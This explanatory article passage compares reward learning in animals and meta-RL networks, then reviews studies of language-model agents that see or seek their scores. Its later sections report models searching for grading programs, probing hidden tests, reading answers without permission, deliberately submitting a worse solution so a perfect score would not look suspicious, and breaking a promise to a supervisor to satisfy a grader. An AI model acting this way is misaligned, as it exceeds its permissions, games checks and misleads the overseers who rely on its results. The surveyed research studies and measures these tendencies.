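Sun and colleagues also decoded the value of leaving the current patch from prefrontal activity. Early in learning, a reward lowered this estimate, but later the estimate rose even after a reward. The rats had learned to interpret the same event differently. They also collected more food as a result, so their behaviour is consistent with pursuing reward as well as with using it as evidence. The experiment tests only part of the theory because it did not examine changes in the connections.

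### Criticisms of the theory

Similar activity in a brain and a network is weak evidence that both learned in the same way. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) compared recordings from two monkeys with 40 recurrent networks on a task in which the better option switched once. In both the monkeys and the networks, activity accumulated evidence from reward outcomes that a switch had occurred. But the researchers trained the networks to imitate the choices of a Bayesian model, without reinforcement learning, so the resemblance may come from the demands of the task rather than from how each system learned it.

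In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, a response to a broader proposal to explain human thinking with meta-learned models, Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) object that models of this general kind are hard to interpret and falsify. The 2018 theory does make some testable predictions, including that damage to the prefrontal cortex should remove knowledge of the task's structure from dopamine signals. The evidence from Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues is mixed. In their earlier work, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex degraded rats' dopamine prediction errors, but in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), they found that the signals also depended on the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The rats needed it to infer which block of the task they were in. *Hidden state inference requires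 abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* comes to a similar conclusion in mice. The fast learning system is therefore unlikely to be in the prefrontal cortex alone.

Dopamine also does more than provide a training signal. Naudé, Sarazin and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, attribute to it both a teaching effect and an immediate effect on motivation. This fits the two-step experiment, where activating dopamine neurons at the outcome made mice start the next round sooner but did not change what they chose.

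### What carries over to artificial agents

The most transferable result is that reward can guide the next choice without acting through the signal that reinforces behaviour. The mice got information about reward from sounds and water, much as the bandit agent gets it from a chime.

It is less clear that an RL² agent would use reward as these mice did. In the model of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, prediction trains the memory, and reinforcement trains only the part that uses the memory to choose actions. Their model resembles the predictive agent that Kuo and colleagues compared with RL². In RL², the return also trains the memory, so the memory has more opportunity to specialize in whatever raises reward.

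An experimenter also cannot separate the two loops in a brain as cleanly as in a network, because a mouse's connections never stop changing. In mice, a single dopamine burst after a choice was enough to affect the next choice, whereas one false training reward would barely change an RL² agent's next pull at a learning rate of 0.00005.

Water matters to a thirsty mouse regardless of what its dopamine neurons do. The closest artificial equivalent is an agent in a maze with a visible target. An experimenter could keep the outer loop running and falsify only the training reward, then falsify only the reward input, and compare how quickly the agent stops seeking the target in each case.

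## Language-model agents that see their scores

An RL² network starts training with no information about reward and can get it only from its inputs and weight updates. A language model already has a great deal of this information before reinforcement learning begins, because its developers first train it to predict text that includes accounts of exams, software tests, grading and reinforcement learning. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Whether the model sees its scores during this stage depends on how they set up the training.

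### Two ways to train on a score

Usually the model writes a whole answer or works through a task before an automatic grader scores the result. The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. If a success scores 10, a failure scores 0, and 6 of 24 attempts succeed, the average is 2.5, so each success has an advantage of 7.5 and each failure has one of −2.5. The update makes the successes more probable and the failures less probable. The model is formally a reward-blind agent, because the grader computes the score after the model finishes and the next attempt begins with no record of it.

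A language-model agent that isn't shown its reward may still see stand-ins for it. A coding agent, for example, can usually run tests on its program and read which ones passed. The test results are as informative as a reward input if the grader runs the same tests, but they are a less accurate indicator of reward if the grader uses hidden ones.

Developers can give a language model several attempts at each task, keeping the earlier attempts and some feedback in its *context*, the text it processes before acting. They train the model on the combined reward from all the attempts. This reproduces the RL² design, with the context in place of the hidden state.

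### Training across attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in this way. Their method, LaMer, runs each trial as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.
2. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
3. If it fails, a prompt reports the failure and asks the model to write down what went wrong and a new plan.
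4. The model starts again from the same initial position, with its earlier attempt and its written reflection in the context. It gets three attempts at most.

The written reflection does the inner loop's work, and the outer loop trains it too, using the reward from the attempt that follows. An action in the first attempt earns credit for what happens later. From the start of a trial, the return is

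G = g₀ + γ_traj · g₁ + γ_traj² · g₂

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the rewards from the three attempts and γ_traj is a discount between attempts. This discount sets the value of a failure that teaches the model something. Suppose a cautious model succeeds 40% of the time on every attempt and learns nothing from its failures. An exploring model succeeds only 20% of the time at first, but 80% of the time after one failure. If a success scores 10 and there is no discounting within attempts, their expected returns are:

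| γ_traj | Cautious model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 8.8 |

With γ_traj at 0, training ignores how an attempt affects later ones and favours caution. Exploring becomes the better strategy above about 0.51. The researchers used 0.6 by default. In their comparisons, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and a simulated online shop, while 0.9 worked better for the logic game MineSweeper.

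The next table compares LaMer with the strongest version of ordinary reinforcement learning tested in the paper. It gives the percentage of tasks each model solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
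| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer starts below the ordinary model in MineSweeper and the shop and then overtakes it, as one would expect from a model that gives up some early success for information. The ordinary model gains very little from extra attempts. If its failures in MineSweeper were independent, three attempts at 52% each would solve 89% of the boards, but it solved only 55%. Part of the gap exists because some boards are harder than others, but the researchers also found that ordinary training makes a model's attempts more alike. LaMer kept more of the original model's variety.

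Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, so LaMer needed no more data. It took about twice as long to train because attempts within a trial have to run one after another. LaMer also transferred better to new kinds of tasks. Both were trained on four kinds of household activity in a text-based world and tested on two others, where LaMer solved 81.0% and 50.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinary model.

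LaMer has the objective and memory of RL², but its reward input carries almost no information. A trial ends with the first success, so the model could infer that its previous attempt failed from the fact that it is trying again, without the failure message. The rest of the record, such as which square held a mine, does vary from trial to trial. The instructions also state the goal, and in Sokoban the model can see whether the boxes are on their squares. LaMer is therefore closer to the agent that infers a hidden wind from its own movements than to a bandit agent, and its improvement between attempts is not evidence that it pursues displayed reward.

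An experiment with the model's memory supports this reading. With only its written reflections, the model did slightly better than when it also had the record of earlier attempts, reaching 56.4% on Sokoban, 80.5% on MineSweeper and 92.8% in the shop. With the record alone, it reached 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. A short note about what went wrong was more useful than the full history, perhaps because it is more focused. Such a note resembles a belief state that people can read.

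### Scores in the prompt

Models can also use scores without any training on multiple attempts. Song and colleagues kept the weights of existing models frozen. After each round, they added the model's answer to the prompt, followed by the word "Reward" and a number. They gave no written feedback.

In two of their tasks, the reward shown to the model was a score it had given its own work. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a solution in four steps, and the same model, under a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and never showed the model the result. After 50 rounds, the model had found a correct solution to 90% of the problems, compared with 49% for repeated independent attempts and 47% for a method in which the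 model criticized its own answers in words.

Here the displayed reward could differ from the true reward, and the true reward still rose. The same thing happened in a writing task. The model saw coherence scores that it had given its own texts, and a separate automatic judge preferred its final texts to those of every competing method. So, at least over 50 rounds, improving against an imperfect displayed score did not reduce quality. This is mild evidence against the worry that such a model will pursue a high score regardless of quality. But a coherence score from the same model is hard to raise without writing coherently, and the tasks offered no easy way to raise the score alone.

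Song and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The model did worse when they replaced every reward with 0, and when they kept only the last three rounds in the prompt. In another test, they showed no scores and asked for an answer unlike all the earlier ones. This did much worse than the full method even when they counted the best answer so far, so the gains don't come only from trying many different answers and keeping the best.

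Removing the scores from the prompt withholds the reward input, and setting them all to zero falsifies it. As with the bandit agents, neither change can show whether the model pursues reward or only uses it as evidence about the task. The standard prompt also instructed the model to build on its highest-scoring answers, so a model that follows instructions would try to raise the score whatever its own goals were.

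The test that best isolated the effect of scores used abstracts of scientific papers published after the model's training data ended. The model had to write each abstract, and the score measured how much of the real abstract's wording its version contained. With independent attempts or written self-criticism, the model soon stopped improving, but with scores it was still improving after 200 rounds. The score was its only information about what the real abstract contained, so it was searching for an unseen target, much like the agent whose goal lies hidden on a semicircle. However, this kind of score doesn't penalize extra words, so it could rise without the abstract getting better.

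Showing a model its scores didn't always work best. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 67% without help, 80% with scores, and 83% with its own written criticism. A score carries little information, and a capable model may get more from a description of its mistake.

The researchers also tested whether the scores affected Qwen3-32B's *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each part of the text influences the processing of later parts. Of 2,048 heads, 597 gave significantly more or less attention to earlier answers depending on their scores, about six times as many as chance would produce. Some favoured high-scoring answers and others low-scoring ones. Attention to low-scoring answers could be useful both to a model that uses reward as evidence and to one that pursues reward and tries to avoid repeating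 failures. The result is a correlation, and some heads may respond to the quality of the writing instead of the score. Changing an answer's score while keeping its text the same would show whether they do.

### When the model goes looking for the grader

Unlike a small network, whose designers choose its inputs, a language-model agent with access to files and programs can partly choose its own. It can therefore give itself a reward input that nobody meant it to have. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during its reinforcement learning often searched for the program that would grade them and opened it. On some tests they did this in up to a third of attempts. The paper also cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made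 intermediate submissions designed to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Agents that look for the grader don't always try for the highest score. In a case from the same paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score would look suspicious. An agent that simply pursued displayed reward would have taken the perfect score. The model seems to have been aiming for a result that would survive inspection.

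Reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit a flawed scoring system even when nobody tells them to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learned to use loopholes deliberately built into four training games. One game rewarded a proxy instead of the real aim, one let the model tamper with its reward, one relied on the model's evaluation of itself, and one involved following rules only in certain contexts.

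*Reward hacking* doesn't require reward pursuit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip. It may do this out of fixed habit, without any representation of a grader. Conversely, a model that cares strongly about its grader can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. To find out whether a model cares about its grader, researchers need to change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

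### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is close to reward pursuit, except that the model need not be shown any reward. The definition also covers a model that wants a high score only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

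The obvious test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, much as an experimenter might falsify the reward shown to an RL² agent. This works badly on capable models because they may suspect a test, which a recurrent network given a false +1 in a maze could not do. One model noticed the stated preference, took it for a trap, and chose the other option. Another sided with the user, saying that a grader would reward this. OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of alignment tests.

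Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model's weights. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader rewards double quotation marks, and used a language model to turn it into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They then trained the model under study to predict these documents, as in its original training on text. The documents described only what the grader rewards, with no examples of AI models acting on it, so the model had no such behavior to imitate.

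At first the researchers changed one belief at a time, but this method failed when they tested it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After seeing documents about a fictional EU law favouring a certain coding style, the model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model could similarly take its grader's preference as a clue to what users want. In the terms used for RL² agents, it would be treating reward as evidence.

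To exclude this, they gave each model two opposite beliefs, for example that the grader rewards double quotation marks and that users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model received the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use double quotation marks, the basic measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user. The user's preference here is like the visible target in a maze. A model that cares about the user and uses the grader only for information no longer needs the grader, because it already has a belief about what the user wants.

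This works only if the model takes the beliefs about users at face value. It might reason that a grader shows what a company really wants better than the company's statements do. It would then follow the grader for its developers' sake, like the maze agent that trusts the display more than the target. The researchers tried to keep the documents for each side similar in tone, number and variety, but they accept that an unnoticed difference could favour one side.

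Researchers tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. In three other kinds of task, it was less reliable for the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

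### Results for o3 and a failed replication

The main experiment used four saved copies of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers tested three harmless features of coding style and set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law as a control. This took 36 fine-tuned models for each stage.

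As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gap between the two sides changed little. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, such as later models absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so recalling them more often, and found none that could account for the trend. The increase was strong in two of the four main kinds of coding task, and small or uncertain in the other two.

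The next test had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
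|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The *log-odds* of a rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)). The researchers use them for coding style because they correct for the limited room a rate near 0% or 100% has to change. On either scale, the late copy depended far more on its belief about the grader. A task that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result.

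The 87% was close to the rate before the model had received any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make the late copy more dishonest. It was already breaking most of its promises, and learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped this. That is what one would expect if the model had already assumed that its grader wanted the task finished.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI, includes a starker example. A user asked a late copy of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. The clue in this case was in the prompt. The researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way.

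None of these results meets Turner's conditions for being proved wrong, which include a model choosing reward without completing the task. In the promise experiment, the model had to break its promise to complete the task, and in the coding experiments it could complete the task in either style. The results do show that the model's behaviour can depend on a belief about its grader, and that this dependence grew during reinforcement learning, which Turner's robot example gives no reason to expect.

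Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to do this, and its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose from 2 points to 15 for a weaker exploiter based on Kimi K2.5, another open model.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This is hard to interpret, because Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its coding. One course project on one model is weak evidence about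 reinforcement learning in general, but so far the rising trend comes from only one company's lineage of models.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

If a grader scores only the finished work, it's not obvious why training would make a model more concerned with its grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a general mechanism, based on an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. In a simple form it takes only a line to derive. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces attempt x, let w(x) be the factor by which an update multiplies that probability, and let z(x) be 1 if the attempt shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of w is 1, and

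change in the trait's frequency = Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · z(x) − Σₓ p(x) · z(x) = covariance of w and z

Suppose the model reasons about its grader in 20% of attempts, and that these attempts pass 70% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time. Overall, 54% pass. If an update makes every passing attempt 1.1 times as probable, it must make failing ones about 0.88 times as probable. Reasoning about the grader then rises from 20% to 20.7% of attempts. The grader rewarded only passing, but the reasoning became more common because it occurred more often in attempts that passed. If both kinds of attempt had passed equally often, its frequency would not have changed. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

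The calculation covers one update on one set of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* pointed in the same direction.

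A rough count helps explain the prediction. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates and splits them evenly across 10 environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment then gets 1,000 updates of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works in every environment gets practice from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

Working out what the grader checks and working out what the user wants are both such strategies. As with RL² agents, varied tasks alone don't favour either one, but training favours following the grader when the grader is wrong. If graders reward the wrong thing in 2% of tasks, a model that follows them scores higher on those tasks and the same on the rest, so the pressure is small but consistent. Højmark and colleagues point out that widening the range of training tasks, the usual remedy when a model has learned the wrong goal, may therefore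 fail against reward-seeking.

### Withholding the score from a model that knows about scores

A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 proposal thought that withholding the reward would make an agent less likely to pursue it. This is hard to dispute when the agent is a small network with no other sign of its reward, such as a bandit agent.

The suggestion fails for a model that can represent its grader without receiving a score. Training like o3's scores attempts after they finish, yet copies of the model from late in training acted on beliefs about the grader that they could have got only from text. These beliefs need not be true. Invented memos changed how often the model kept its word, although no score had ever depended on the memos. By contrast, experimenters can change an RL² agent's estimate of what earns reward only by changing what it observes during the trial or by retraining it on different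 rewards.

A language model already represents reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training only has to make the model use that representation more often. Højmark and colleagues tested copies of o3 for reward-seeking and looked most closely at two, one early and one late in training. These two reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of attempts and acted to satisfy the grader in about 40%, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some of this behavior.

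A model may be concerned with its grader without mentioning it in its text. Højmark and colleagues describe two findings that Anthropic published about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference became clearer as training went on. When researchers pushed the activity away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

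That last result is good evidence that the representation affects what Claude Fable 5 does, but it doesn't establish that the model pursues reward. A model whose only goal was to do its task well could also use a representation of the grader to work out what the task required, and would score lower without it.

Showing a language model its scores may add to whatever reward-seeking it would develop anyway, but nobody appears to have measured this. The models from the LaMer experiments would be a good starting point, since they started from the same model, used the same amount of data, and differ mainly in whether training covered several attempts. But LaMer's failure message never varies, so the experiment would need a third model that sees a numerical score after every attempt. Running the contrastive documents on all three would show how much the displayed score adds to a concern with the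 grader that the model could have developed without it.
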